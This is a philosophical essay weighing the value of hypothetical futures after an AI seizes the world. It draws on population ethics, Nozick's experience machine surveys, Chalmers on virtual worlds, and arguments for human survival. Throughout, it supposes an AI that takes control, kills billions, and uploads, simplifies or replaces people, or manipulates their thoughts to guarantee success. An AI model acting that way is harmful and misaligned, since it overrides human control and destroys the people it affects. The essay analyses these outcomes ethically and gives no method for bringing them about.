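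The model shows what Yudkowsky's claim could mean, but it doesn't show that value actually multiplies. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* observes that with hundreds of factors, the average future might be worth around $10^{-20}$ of a nearly ideal one, which would make almost any realistic world look empty. Moorhouse cautions against this reading in the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, because our own world, with all its harm and pain removed, might achieve only a tiny fraction of the best possible value without being barren or hollow. Likewise, the repeated day could be a terrible waste of the universe and still be good for whoever lives it.

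A hedonist will think the repetition doesn't matter if the beings in the repeated day don't mind it, and will regard boredom as an obstacle to pleasure. *Utopic Nightmares* suggests that once discovery no longer improves people's lives, we could edit boredom out. Its author imagines this leading to a society of identical, perfect individuals and is horrified, but points out that intelligent people from the past would be horrified by us too. One commenter replied that altering his mind to stop caring about learning would be morally repugnant. Another post, *Against Against Boredom*, argues that removing boredom serves our feelings and not our well-being, which will persuade only someone who already thinks well-being is more than feeling.

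Nobody complains, which shows that nobody is suffering from the repetition, but something good could still be missing. Most of us think that death deprives the dead of something, even though they don't mind being dead. Still, a pleasant day is better than no day, so the objection gives a reason to rank the repeated day above Puppets and Nothing left.

A harder question for the hedonist is whether repeating the same day adds any value. Another commenter under *Utopic Nightmares* notes that on some computational theories of consciousness, two copies of a mind matter morally no more than one. If so, a second run of an identical day may add nothing to the first, and a trillion runs would be worth the same as one. A hedonist who wants to count each run has to reject those theories.

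We can't tell from human behaviour how much novelty a good life needs. A commenter under Yudkowsky's *In Praise of Boredom* pointed out that many people happily succeed in the same way year after year, and another that plenty of people love bowling. But the rest of a bowler's life still changes, as her friends grow older, her children leave home and she hears new jokes. Someone replied that even such people would find life unbearable if it were nearly as repetitive as a video game. Yudkowsky may overstate how much novelty most people want and still be right that they want some.

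### Disabled people and simplified populations

Talk of reduced abilities and lower welfare can sound like a judgement on disabled people. People with intellectual disabilities, dementia or profound amnesia have full moral status. Comparing imaginary populations gives nobody a reason to neglect them or care less when they die.

We also can't tell how well someone's life is going from a list of what they can do. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes argues in *The Minority Body* (2016) that physical disability doesn't by itself make a person worse off, although it can bring hardships and other people often add to them. Non-disabled people tend to guess that life with a disability is much worse than disabled people themselves report. That is a reason for caution about Simplified, where we would again be judging from outside. But nobody designed disabled people to say that their lives go well, while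 the beings in Simplified might have been designed to say so.

The claim about Simplified concerns simplifying every mind. A man with an intellectual disability may love his sister, follow a football team and have favourite songs. He doesn't need to be able to write songs, because he lives among people who can, and who can also treat his illnesses and argue for his rights. If an AI leaves a whole population unable to do these things, there are no new songs, and nobody can notice what has gone wrong and fix it. One can consistently think this would be a great loss and that the man's life is worth as much as anyone's.

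This reply is limited, because if the AI's creatures had only the limitations that many people live with now, and had friends, interests and things to look forward to, there would be little reason to think their lives were much worse than ours. The horror of that version of Simplified would lie mainly in the killing and the AI's control. The population example that follows involves much more severe limitations, and its low welfare figure describes imaginary creatures, not any group of human beings.

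### Ten billion full lives or a hundred trillion simple ones

Simple minds might need few resources, so the AI could make very many of them. For example, 100 trillion simplified beings, each at a welfare level of 1, might replace 10 billion people with full lives, each at level 80. A life at level 0 is neither better nor worse for the one living it than no life at all.

| Way of comparing | 10 billion full lives at 80 | 100 trillion simplified lives at 1 | Which is better |
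|---|---|---|---|
| Total welfare | $8 \times 10^{11}$ | $10^{14}$ | Simplified |
| Average welfare | 80 | 1 | Full |
| Total above a critical level of 2 | $7.8 \times 10^{11}$ | $-10^{14}$ | Full |

The simplified world is 125 times as good by total welfare. Someone who accepts that measure and judges risks by expected value should prefer a 1% chance of the simplified world, and a 99% chance of nothing, to the certainty of 10 billion full lives. Even if the full lives were at level 8,000, their total welfare would be $8 \times 10^{13}$, still less than the simplified world's.

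The result depends on the size of the population. An AI with residual care might make only 10 billion simplified beings, with a total welfare of $10^{10}$. That is one eightieth of the total for full lives, so the outcome is worse on the total view too. The welfare level of 1 per simplified being is also an assumption. A hedonist might put a mind in constant bliss at 80 or higher, however simple it was, and would see no loss of welfare.

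Parfit called the general result the Repugnant Conclusion. His original statement, quoted in *Repugnant Conclusion* (Ryberg 2019), starts from ten billion or more people who all live extremely well. It says that we can always imagine a far bigger population that would be better, if nothing else differed, even though its members' lives were barely worth living. In *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?* (2016), Parfit compares this to getting a greater mass of milk from a vast heap of bottles that each contain a single drop.

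A level of 1 can describe very different lives. Parfit considers people who live for one ecstatic hour, and people whose many joys barely outweigh their many miseries. He finds the Repugnant Conclusion less repugnant for the very short lives, because some of the best things in life would still exist. In the version closest to Simplified, lives contain nothing bad and very little good. He first pictured people with only muzak and potatoes, but realised that people like us would not fit this description, because some of us would compose long poems in our heads, and some political prisoners have lived fairly well in solitary confinement. So he supposed that the beings were psychologically much simpler than we are. By removing abilities, the AI would remove what people use to make a poor situation bearable.

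### Ways of avoiding the conclusion

Judging populations by average welfare avoids the conclusion but has strange results. One person at level 81 would be better than 10 billion at 80, and adding a billion very happy people at 79 to those 10 billion would make the world worse. According to the survey *Population Ethics*, variable-value theories behave like the total view for small populations and like the average view for large ones. Parfit discusses a related view, in which extra good lives add less and less value, up to a limit. He objects that extra lives of misery surely don't matter less and less as their number grows, and that it isn't plausible to treat only the good lives this way.

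On the critical-level view, a life adds value to a world only if its welfare is above some level higher than zero. If lives below that level count against a world, as in the table, 100 trillion contented creatures score $-10^{14}$, while ten billion people in torment at level $-100$ score only about $-10^{12}$. The torment is therefore the much better outcome on this view. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius calls this the Sadistic Conclusion. Parfit thinks the name is unfair, because people who hold the view would regret both outcomes, but he can't see how the view could be true. In a milder version, lives between zero and the critical level have no value either way, so it wouldn't matter whether they were close to reasonably good or barely worth living.

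The Repugnant Conclusion is hard to dismiss because a series of modest steps leads to it. In Parfit's figures, world A has some number of people at level 100. The next world has the same number at 101, plus a million times as many others at 95. That seems better, since some people live better than anyone in A and the others have excellent lives. In world B, everyone in this larger population is at 99, which raises the total and removes the inequality. If B is better still, it is also better than A, even though everyone in B is slightly worse off than the people in A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* explains that arguments of this kind can be repeated until everyone's welfare is very low.

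Parfit rejects the claim that B is better than the world before it, because the best lives in B are slightly worse and he thinks comparisons between things that differ in quality may be imprecise. In his example, being a doctor may be neither better nor worse than being a fairly successful writer or a slightly more successful one, even though it is plainly better to be the more successful writer. So a series of steps in which no world is worse than the last can end in a much worse world. Parfit admits that his claim about B isn't plausible in itself, but he finds the Repugnant Conclusion much harder to believe.

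Parfit can then hold that some number of excellent lives is better than any number of much poorer ones, even though each extra poor life adds some value. Critics say that wherever the line between excellent and poor lives is drawn, its position will be absurd. Parfit tests this objection by imagining people who stop developing at younger and younger ages. He accepts that no number of the best adult lives would be better than every possible number of lives that stop developing at 12, and that the same holds for each step from 12 down to 1. But he insists that enough of the best adult lives would be better than any number of lives that never develop past infancy or early childhood. He would not choose such a life for himself, however long it lasted.

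On Parfit's view, therefore, how much the AI simplified the beings matters more than how many it made, whereas on the total view only the number matters. If the beings in Simplified had the abilities of bright twelve-year-olds, a large enough population of them might not be worse than 10 billion of us, as far as their welfare goes. If they were closer to creatures that watch readouts and approve, neither 100 trillion of them nor any larger number would compensate for losing us.

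## The experience machine and life inside a simulation

Suppose that the uploads in Scanned are conscious, keep all their abilities and enjoy most of their days. A hedonist, who thinks only how a life feels matters, would find nothing missing from theirs. Many people would say something had gone wrong, because the houses and the weather exist only inside a computer. Philosophers have argued about this reaction for half a century, mostly through one thought experiment.

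### Nozick's machine

In *The Experience Machine* (1974), the American philosopher Robert Nozick imagines a machine that can give you any experience you want. You float in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain, thinking and feeling that you are writing a great novel or making a friend, and you believe it is really happening. Every two years you come out for a few minutes or hours to choose your next experiences from a large library. Other people can plug in too, so nobody needs you to stay outside and look after them. Nozick asks whether you should plug in for life.

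Nozick expected most people to refuse to plug in, and he gave three reasons. First, we want to do certain things, and often we want the experience of doing them only because we want to do them. Second, we want to be a certain kind of person, but Nozick thought there would be no fact of the matter about whether someone who has floated in a tank for years is brave, kind or witty. He called plugging in "a kind of suicide". Third, the machine confines us to a world that people have made, and many of us want to stay open to contact with something deeper.

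Nozick then imagined machines that would fix these faults. A transformation machine would turn you into the sort of person you want to be, and a result machine would produce in the world whatever results you would have produced. He thought we would still decline to use them, because the machines would be living our lives for us.

In 1989 Robert Nozick added an example that doesn't involve a machine. A man takes pride in his art, his marriage and his children, and never finds out that critics laugh at him behind his back, his wife has affairs and his children detest him. Few of us would want our own children to have such a life, however happy it felt.

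### Asking people whether they would plug in

Many philosophers took people's expected refusal to enter the machine as proof that well-being can't consist only of pleasant experiences. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, one researcher listed 28 scholars who had written that the argument succeeds. But the argument relies on a claim about what people would choose and why, which nobody tested for decades.

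De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, reversed the choice by asking people whether they would leave the experience machine. In his story, as The Chronicle of Higher Education describes it, a man comes to your door and tells you that, through some mix-up, your brain is in an experience machine and your whole life so far has been a computer program. He offers to unplug you. De Brigard told one group of undergraduates nothing about their real lives, another that they were really prisoners in a maximum-security prison in West Virginia, and a third that they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco.

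Dan Weijers, a philosopher at the University of Waikato, wanted a version of the thought experiment that didn't favour either answer. His paper *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2014) includes a story about a stranger, Boris, who has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. Boris must now settle permanently in one or the other, and he won't remember choosing. Participants had to say which would be best for Boris himself.

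In *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, Rowland (2017) objected that Boris's two possible lives aren't equally pleasant. A person could think that contact with reality is good for us and still advise Boris to choose the machine, because he would be so much happier there. Rowland therefore gave people the same story, except that Boris would be equally happy either way.

*Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers 2018), a set of talk slides, reports a later experiment that tested how much of the reluctance comes from losing other people. One group could enter a machine in which they would meet only imitations of people. Another group had the same offer but learned that all their family and friends had already entered machines of their own, so staying outside would mean living without them.

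The table gives the results, along with two from Hindriks and Douven (2018) that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports. One version of their study replaced the machine with a pill.

| Study | Who answered | The choice | Chose the machine or pill |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Brigard | 24 undergraduates | Already plugged in, real life unknown | 46% |
| De Brigard | 24 undergraduates | Already plugged in, really a prisoner | 87% |
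| De Brigard | 24 undergraduates | Already plugged in, really a rich artist | 50% |
| Weijers's 2014 study | 79 people | Nozick's original machine | 16% |
| Weijers's 2014 study | 82 people | Boris, much happier in the machine | 54.5% |
| Rowland | 81 online workers | Boris, equally happy either way | Under 10% |
| Hindriks and Douven | Not given | Short version of Nozick's machine | 29% |
| Hindriks and Douven | Not given | A pill that gives pleasant experiences | 53% |
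| Weijers's 2018 talk | 140 online workers | A private machine | 42% |
| Weijers's 2018 talk | 101 online workers | A private machine, with family and friends already in theirs | 68% |

Comparing rows from different studies doesn't prove much, because both the groups and the wording differ. De Brigard's groups also had only 24 students each, so the difference between the 54% who chose reality in the unknown-life version and the 50% who chose it in the Monaco version is one student. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the 13% who chose prison as its figure for the reversed scenario. But the prison version is by far the least favourable test of whether people value reality, since someone can care about reality and still not want to spend the rest of their life in a cell.

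Unlike the machine, the pill changes how people feel while they go on perceiving the world around them, so a man who takes it still meets his actual friends. The jump from 29% to 53% may therefore mean that people worry less about artificial pleasure than about being cut off from the world. Hindriks and Douven also asked about a pill that improves people's general functioning, and 89% said they would take it.

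Philosophers refuse the machine about as often as Weijers's students. In the PhilPapers Survey, Bourget and Chalmers found that about 77% would not enter it and 13% would. Löhr (2019), in *The experience machine and the expertise defense*, reports evidence against the view that philosophical training leads to better answers. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosophers in his study answered different versions only slightly more consistently than other people did. Of the philosophers who chose reality, 46% misread or overrode some part of the story, against 39% of the laypeople. Some answered that they couldn't abandon a husband and son, although the story was supposed to rule out obligations to others. Many philosophers have also read in textbooks that one should refuse.

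### Status quo bias and the reversal test

De Brigard attributes his results to status quo bias, an irrational preference for leaving things as they are. On this account, people refuse to enter Nozick's machine because they would have to give up the life they know, and many refuse to leave De Brigard's machine for the same reason. If that were the whole explanation, the refusals would not be evidence about the value of reality.

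In 2006, Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed the reversal test, a general way of detecting status quo bias. Suppose someone thinks that making people more intelligent would have bad consequences overall. If they think making people less intelligent would also be bad, they are claiming that intelligence is now at or near its best possible level. They may have a good explanation for this, but they need to give it, and if they can't, we have reason to suspect bias.

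A stronger form of the test answers people who say that any change has downsides. Suppose a chemical in the water supply will lower everyone's intelligence, and doctors offer a therapy that raises it by the same amount. Most of us would accept the therapy. Years later the chemical is about to disappear, so people will become more intelligent than they were at the start unless the doctors undo the therapy. If we wouldn't want them to undo it, we seem to think the higher level is better, and there is a strong case that the therapy would have been good even without the chemical.

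The tests are less decisive about simulations, partly because moving into a simulation isn't obviously a change along a single scale. Someone who objects to spending more of life in virtual settings may well think we should spend less of it there than we do now, and the test doesn't count against that view. People can also have good reasons for staying where they are. If a woman has lived in a simulation for forty years and has a marriage, a garden and friends there, she would lose all of them by leaving. Her reluctance to leave isn't irrational merely because an outsider would call the garden virtual.

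In the Boris experiments, support for the machine rose by about 40 percentage points between Nozick's original story and the final version. Weijers attributes 16 of those points to removing distractions from the story, 12 to asking about a stranger instead of oneself, and 12 to making Boris's past half machine and half reality. So status quo bias explains perhaps a third of the change, if each step isolates the factor it was meant to.

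Rowland points out that in De Brigard's story, status quo bias favours staying in the machine, because you already live there. Yet about half of those offered an unknown life, or the life of a rich artist, chose to leave, which would have meant giving up everyone they had ever met. Some may have been curious, but the result fits the idea that many people care enough about whether their lives are real to accept a large loss.

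### What the surveys do to Nozick's argument

When pleasure was equal, 73 of Rowland's 81 participants told Boris to choose the real life. People seem to value both reality and pleasure, and to be willing to trade one for the other. That would explain why they reject the machine when it offers nothing extra, are divided when it offers much more pleasure, and mostly stay in it when the alternative is prison.

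However, Weijers and Nicholls (2018), in *Nozick's experience machine thought experiment has many problems*, argue that comparisons like this one have a flaw, which they call the freebie problem. If Boris is equally happy in both lives, he gives up no happiness by choosing the real one. The real life therefore has the higher expected value for anyone who thinks there is any chance that reality is good for its own sake, even someone almost sure that only pleasure matters. Choosing it shows that people give reality some weight, but not how much.

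Rowland says that most participants who chose the real life explained in their comments that reality matters in itself, and only one of the 73 said he would have tossed a coin. This answers the complaint that the survey should have offered a third option, but it doesn't show how much happiness the people who chose the real life would have given up.

Even if 90% of people preferred reality, they might all be wrong, so none of these percentages directly shows what is good. The argument works better as an inference to the best explanation, in which reality's value best explains why so many reflective people value it. But the surveys suggest other explanations, such as distrust of the technology and attachment to the life one has, so Nozick's argument is less decisive than textbooks made it seem. Stevenson (2018), in *Experience Machines, Conflicting Intuitions and the Bipartite Characterization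 of Well-being*, describes hedonists who go further, claiming that the argument fails because the conflicting results show no widespread preference for reality. That claim goes too far, given what people chose when pleasure was held equal.

Researchers also try to exclude considerations that matter a great deal in the test cases. They count an answer as faulty if the participant worries that the machine might malfunction or feels a duty to someone outside it, because neither is relevant to whether pleasure is the only thing that is good for us. But both matter to whether Scanned is a catastrophe, because the machine's owner is an AI that took over the world and the people inside can no longer help anything outside. A hedonist about well-being could still think the outcome terrible for those reasons.

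### From a private machine to a shared world

Nozick's user differs from the inhabitants of the test cases. She chooses to leave a real life, and everyone she meets inside is a product of the machine. In Scanned, the AI moves everyone, without asking, into what may be a single world. The people in Newly made have never lived anywhere else.

Nozick's reasons for refusing the experience machine are much weaker in a shared simulation. An upload who writes a novel there has to think of the plot and find the words herself, and other people may dislike the result, so she is doing something as well as having the experience of doing it. She also has a character. If she runs into a burning simulated house to fetch a neighbour, she feels the heat, and the neighbour is a conscious person who might otherwise suffer, so it makes sense to call her brave.

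Nozick's complaint about a merely man-made world is harder to answer. The AI or its program put everything in the simulated landscape there, so digging in it will not teach a geologist how the Earth formed. Still, the inhabitants can prove theorems in mathematics, which nobody made, and come to know one another. If the AI gave them a telescope connected to the outside, they could study the physical universe as we do.

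In 1989 Nozick considered a machine that gives everyone coordinated parts of the same illusion, as if they were all floating in one tank. He thought this might be less objectionable but was still objectionable, because we want to share something actual. His answer assumes that what these people see together is an illusion. In the same passage he mentions the question of whether the machine's experiences might themselves make up a real world, but sets it aside as a matter of metaphysics.

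### Chalmers on virtual worlds

In his 2022 book *Reality+*, Chalmers argues that virtual worlds are real. A tree in a simulation, for example, corresponds to a data structure that the computer stores and updates, so something exists there. The tree can block your path, drop leaves on your lawn and keep growing while nobody is looking. Chalmers concludes that it is a real object made of bits, and that a visitor who knows it is virtual and sees it as virtual is not under an illusion.

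The argument needs a further step for people who have always lived in the simulation. Physics describes the structure of matter, meaning how things affect one another and us. If the simulation has the same structure, the things its inhabitants call trees play the same part in their lives as trees do in ours, and their word "tree" has never referred to anything else. So when one of them says there is a tree in the garden, she is right. By the same reasoning, Chalmers argues, if we discovered that our universe was a simulation, we would have learned that atoms are made of bits, and trees would still exist.

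He then argues that life in a virtual world can in principle be as good as life outside one. Its inhabitants can have friends, careers and political quarrels, and can achieve difficult things. He distinguishes such worlds from Nozick's machine partly because the machine delivers preprogrammed experiences, whereas a virtual world responds to what people do in it.

There is some weak evidence for the same view. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, cites Second Life, an online world where users find meaning and fulfilment in simulated surroundings. But these users interact with other living people through their avatars, and they can log out and return to the physical world. Their experience supports the claim that friends who meet in a virtual place can have a genuine friendship, but it isn't evidence of what a person would miss after leaving the physical world forever.

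One objection is that matter may have some nature beyond its structure, and that a data structure would lack this nature, just as Seth holds that a simulated storm lacks wetness. If so, the simulated tree differs somewhat from a physical one. But it is hard to see why this would make anyone's life worse, since hardly anybody values sitting under a tree because of the inner nature of its electrons.

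People who move from the physical world into a simulation face a more practical difficulty. The woman in Scanned learned the word "Lisbon" in the physical Lisbon. If nobody tells her about the scan, she falsely believes that she is walking home through the streets where she grew up. Chalmers accepts that someone who has recently entered a simulation without knowing it would have many false beliefs, although the meanings of their words might shift if they stayed long enough. Even if she knows about the scan, she has lost things that she valued for their history, such as the ring her grandmother wore, and has only perfect copies of them.

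The argument also depends on the AI simulating the world in some detail. To save resources, an AI might compute only what somebody is looking at, and only well enough to satisfy them. An astronomer in the simulated town might spend ten years predicting the return of a comet. If the simulation calculates the comet's orbit by consistent rules, she has discovered something about her world. If it just draws a bright dot wherever she expects one, there was nothing to discover, and her achievement is as empty as that of Nozick's deceived artist. Both cases would look the same to her, but Chalmers's argument that virtual things are real applies much better to the first.

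### Four things that can be wrong with a simulated life

Nozick's machine combines isolation, deception, scripted success and the loss of a former life. A simulation can lack all of these faults, and a physical life can have some of them. The husband whose family secretly despises him lives in the physical world but is deceived about almost everything he cares about. The table shows how far each fault appears in the test cases, assuming that software minds have experiences.

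| Case | Alone among imitations | Deceived | Success scripted | Former life lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nozick's machine | Yes | Yes, because the user forgets plugging in | Mostly, though the 1989 version can include chance | Yes, by choice |
| Scanned | No, if everyone shares one world | Only if the AI hides the move | Depends on the AI | Yes, by force, though family and friends come too |
| Newly made | No, if they share one world | Yes, if the AI gives them a false past | Depends on the AI | No, but the people they replaced lost everything |
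| Simplified | Probably not | Perhaps not, if they have no beliefs about their origins | Largely, because the AI decides what pleases them | No, but the people they replaced lost everything |
| Chosen uploading | No | No | Only if people want it | Partly, by choice |

Isolation is the fault that an inhabitant would find hardest to notice. If the AI in Scanned put each upload in a separate world with imitations of the others, they would all believe that they still lived with their families. A husband would talk every evening to an imitation of his wife that was not a real person, while she talked to an imitation of him in another world. On most views, this is a serious loss even if neither ever suspects. Weijers's participants seem to have minded isolation less than one might expect, since 68% accepted a private machine once their families had entered their own. But their alternative was to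 have no contact with their families at all, whereas the AI could run the uploads together.

Deception could be worst in Newly made, where the AI might give each new adult memories of a childhood that never happened. A man who has existed for a week might grieve for a mother who never lived. He could be right about his house and his neighbours but wrong about his whole past. The AI could avoid this by telling the new people where they came from, or by starting them as infants. They would then know that they live in a simulation, and by Chalmers's argument their ordinary beliefs would be true. They might feel about the billions who died as some people feel when they learn that others were driven off their family's land.

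An AI with residual care might be especially likely to guarantee people's success. If training left it with a drive to see people pleased, it could arrange for every novel to win praise and every marriage proposal to be accepted, much as in the ending by Yudkowsky and Soares where the AI grants people's every apparent wish. If the other people are conscious, the AI could do this only by interfering with their thoughts, and then the praise would no longer be theirs. Nozick's worry that a machine would live our lives for us applies fully to such a world, however many people share it, but much less to one where the AI sets the laws of nature and then leaves people to succeed or fail.

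In Simplified, the AI instead fixes the creatures' tastes in advance. They may really perform their small tasks and really enjoy them, with nothing false about their pleasure. Hardly anyone would call a dog deceived because it enjoys chasing a ball. The objection to these lives therefore belongs mainly to the dispute about how much reduced minds are missing.

Inglis (2021) surveyed people about something like an extreme version of Simplified. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that she described a machine that gives a constant high, like heroin, with no virtual world, and supposed that every sentient being was connected to it. She asked participants at a Chinese university whether this was a good future that we should try to achieve, and only 5.3% agreed. The question is a doubtful test of hedonism about well-being, since people may have been making a moral judgement about the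 whole world or imagining that the high would become boring. But a judgement about the whole world is relevant to whether an outcome would be a catastrophe. The survey doesn't show what the same people would think of the creatures in AI 2027, however, because those creatures have something to do all day.

Chosen uploading has the fewest of these faults, but people could introduce them later. A widow might choose to live with an imitation of her husband and to forget that it is one. She would then be in Nozick's machine by her own choice, while her friends knew the truth. A free society of uploads would have to decide whether to allow this, as ours does with drugs, and whether to let her reverse a choice she no longer remembers.

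How much the faults matter also depends on the alternative. Nozick asked whether the machine would give us the very best life, and he explicitly left out comparisons with lives of torture. Most of De Brigard's students would choose an unreal life over a real prison cell. Similarly, someone who would never choose to plug in can think that Scanned, even with some deception, is far better for the people in it than Nothing left, provided that their lives are good and they remain the same people. That person can also see Scanned as a great loss compared with keeping the world they had.

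## The value of the body, the species and the human line

In the best possible version of Newly made, there are a trillion simulated people. They are happy and conscious, have all our abilities and share one rich world, and the AI has told them where they came from. The objections about puppets, reduced minds and private illusions don't apply here, yet many people would still feel that something had gone terribly wrong.

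People who object to Newly made might be objecting to any of three things: the new people have no living human bodies; nobody gave birth to them or brought them up, so the chain of human generations has broken; and the AI killed eight billion people. Because the case combines all three, it is easy to mistake one objection for another. Reserve and Chosen uploading help to separate them. In Reserve, nearly everyone has died, but living bodies remain and people may still bring up their children. In Chosen uploading, nobody dies against their will and families can stay together, but people no longer have living bodies.

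### Whether extinction is bad beyond the deaths

Émile Torres has sorted opinions on whether it would be bad if a superintelligent AI killed everyone. Torres separates Going Extinct, the process of dying out, from Being Extinct, the condition afterwards in which there are no humans. Nearly everyone agrees that Going Extinct would be bad if it caused suffering or cut lives short, but people disagree about whether Being Extinct would itself be bad.

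On equivalence views, extinction is bad only because of the deaths and suffering it involves, so it differs from other catastrophes only in scale. On further-loss views, extinction is also bad because of what else would be lost, such as the good lives of future people or the chance to finish what science has begun. Parfit thought the difference between losing 99% of humanity and losing all of it was much greater than the difference between peace and losing 99%. Pro-extinctionists think it would be better if there were no humans, because life contains too much suffering or because we do too much harm to the rest of nature. Most still condemn killing anyone to bring this about.

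Torres, who holds a qualified equivalence view, imagines an AI that persuades everyone that having children is wrong, so that the species dies out over about 120 years. An equivalence theorist finds nothing bad in this if the persuasion was honest, and most pro-extinctionists would welcome it. A further-loss theorist still considers it a disaster. The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick thought that a universal refusal to have children would be the greatest crime imaginable.

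These positions were designed for an AI that leaves nothing worthwhile behind, so they have to be extended to cover Newly made. The philosopher Jan Narveson, an equivalence theorist, thinks we have reason to make people happy but no reason to create happy people. He would have to judge Newly made as bad as Nothing left, because the same people die in both. A further-loss theorist's verdict depends on what the further loss is. If only the number of good lives matters, a trillion happy simulated people might make up for it. Günther Anders, a critic of nuclear weapons, feared that extinction would be a second death for everyone who had ever lived, since nobody would remember them. The new people could remember us if the AI gave them our history.

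Other philosophers have described losses that no number of happy newcomers would make good.

### Minds as the activity of living bodies

In *Phenomenology of Perception* (1945), the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty describes an organist who needs only an hour's practice to perform on an organ whose keys and stops are in unfamiliar places. That is too little time to memorise a plan of the organ, so his knowledge of it must lie largely in his hands and feet. Merleau-Ponty concluded that the body is not equipment that the mind owns and steers. In his view, we have a world to think about because we have bodies. For example, a stair looks climbable only to a creature that climbs.

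The philosopher Evan Thompson extends this idea to single cells in *Mind in Life* (2007). A bacterium swims towards sugar, and the sugar counts as food because the bacterium must keep rebuilding itself or die. Thompson sees the human mind as a far more elaborate form of the same activity, carried on by a whole body in its surroundings. In 2010 he and Diego Cosmelli considered the brain in a vat, a favourite example of philosophers who think the rest of the body is dispensable. They argued that the vat would amount to a substitute body, because it would have to feed the brain, remove its waste, regulate its chemistry and answer its signals from moment to moment.

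If a mind only needs a body of some kind, the AI in *Scanned* can simulate one, including its pulse and hunger. But if a mind needs a living body that can really die, uploads don't have human minds, and the objection becomes the biological argument about consciousness.

Someone who accepts that uploads are conscious may still think that losing the body matters. Hunger, illness, sex, pregnancy and ageing shape most of what people care about, from cooking to inheritance. A simulated body could have all of these, but only as adjustable settings. An upload might turn off her tiredness or restore herself from a copy after a fall, and courage would mean something different among people who could do that. But medicine has long been changing bodily life in the same direction, and few people think that painkillers made us less human or that a cure for ageing would end humanity. An embodiment theorist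 can reply that medicine leaves people with a living body, whereas a simulated body is a set of numbers that a computer updates. This reply will convince only people who already think that living matter is essential.

*Antiqua et Nova*, a note comparing human and artificial intelligence that two Vatican departments published in January 2025, gives a religious account of embodiment. In Catholic teaching a person is a unity of body and soul, so the body is part of who the person is. The note says the whole person exercises and develops intelligence through bodily experience and relationships. It criticises transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome human limits, for regarding the body as an obstacle. It also holds that people have dignity because they are made in the image of God, so their worth doesn't depend on their abilities.

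By this standard, giving the new people in Newly made all our abilities would not make them human, and the people in Reserve would keep their full dignity however much the AI had diminished them. A Catholic could also think that uploading imitates the wrong kind of life after death, because the Church's hope includes the resurrection of the body. Many readers don't share the premises behind these conclusions, but a secular reader can still accept that abilities are a poor measure of human worth, which counts against any argument for replacing us with something cleverer.

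### Jonas and the duty that there be human beings

Hans Jonas, a German-born philosopher, also built his ethics on the living body. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979) he argued that modern technology had given us a new duty to act in ways compatible with "the permanence of genuine human life". Humans are the only creatures we know of who can take responsibility for what they do, so if we vanished, responsibility would vanish too. Jonas thought that preventing this was the first duty of responsible beings. He didn't base this duty on the rights of future people, because people who never come to exist have no rights for us to violate.

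The word "genuine" matters in Reserve. Jonas worried that drugs and genetic engineering might let the species live on without any truly responsible people in it. An AI that altered its captives until they welcomed its rule would bring this about, even if their bodies were perfectly healthy.

Newly made simulated people are a harder case for Jonas. They could make promises, feel guilty and answer for their actions, so by his own reasoning responsibility would still exist. He would nevertheless have rejected them. In *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966) he argued that only an organism, which must keep taking in matter to survive, has anything at stake, and that a machine steering towards a target has no purpose of its own. This claim is more doubtful than his claim about responsibility, but without it he has no reason to exclude them.

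Jonas also gives the clearest reason to worry about Chosen uploading. He held that people may gamble with their own lives but not with the existence of humankind, however great the prize. If everyone uploads and software turns out to be incapable of experience, nobody will be left to correct the mistake. This objection would hold even if everyone voted to upload, but not if a sizeable population stayed behind.

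### Keeping what already exists

In *Rescuing conservatism*, the left-wing political philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011) defends a bias towards keeping valuable things that already exist, even when something more valuable could replace them. He argues that we can value a thing as the particular thing it is, or for its special relation to us, and not only for how much value it contains. He adds that we shouldn't treat everything as ours to reshape. The bias isn't absolute, according to a review of *Finding Oneself in the Other*, the collection that includes the essay.

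Cohen imagines someone who destroys a fine statue to make a slightly better one. He says this person has treated the statue as a mere container for beauty. By analogy, an AI that destroys humanity to run happier minds has treated us as containers for happiness. Mogensen notes in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that some writers consider humanity itself a fitting object of this kind of conservative care.

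Cohen's principle needs limits, however. Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, points out that we have no reason to prolong one pleasant sensation when a better one could replace it, and that we don't try to preserve sandcastles for ever. He also observes that Cohen's bias favours whatever exists now. Suppose a forged book had replaced a lost work by Aristotle, and we could recover the original only by destroying the forgery. Cohen's principle would give us a reason to keep the forgery and none to recover the original. Similarly, once the AI has finished its work in Newly made, the principle protects the simulated people and gives no reason to bring back *Homo sapiens* from stored embryos.

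Nebel prefers a different view, that we should preserve things worth caring about for their own sake when continuing to exist is good *for them*. Many philosophers think that coming into existence can't be better for someone than never existing. Killing a woman is bad for her, and if they are right, creating another woman gives nobody a benefit that could offset the harm. This explains very well what is wrong with Newly made, but it may not give us a reason to preserve humanity beyond the individual people. If only creatures with feelings can fare well or badly, nothing is bad for the human species itself, and the objection is to the killing. Nebel is inclined to think that ecosystems, artworks and friendships can fare well or badly too. On that wider view, the end of the species might be bad for the species even in Chosen uploading, where it might not be bad for any of its members.

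Someone who adds up value can try to accommodate Cohen's point. Sass (2021) argues in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* that many of Cohen's cases make sense if a thing's history is part of its value. Humanity's roughly 300,000 years of history would then give it value that a population the AI created last week lacks. But if history is one value among others, a large enough number of happy newcomers could outweigh it, and Cohen wanted to resist such exchanges.

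### The people who come after us

Samuel Scheffler, a philosopher at New York University, argues from our attachments, using two thought experiments. In one, summarised in Bioethics Today's *The Importance of the Collective Afterlife for Human Values*, you learn that you will live out your normal life but that the Earth will be destroyed thirty days after your death. In the other, people have become infertile and the species is about to disappear. Although nobody dies early in the infertility scenario, Scheffler conjectures that many of us would lose heart, and that activities we now find worthwhile, including some with no obvious connection to the future, would start to seem pointless. If he is right, we depend more than we realise on strangers who will live after us.

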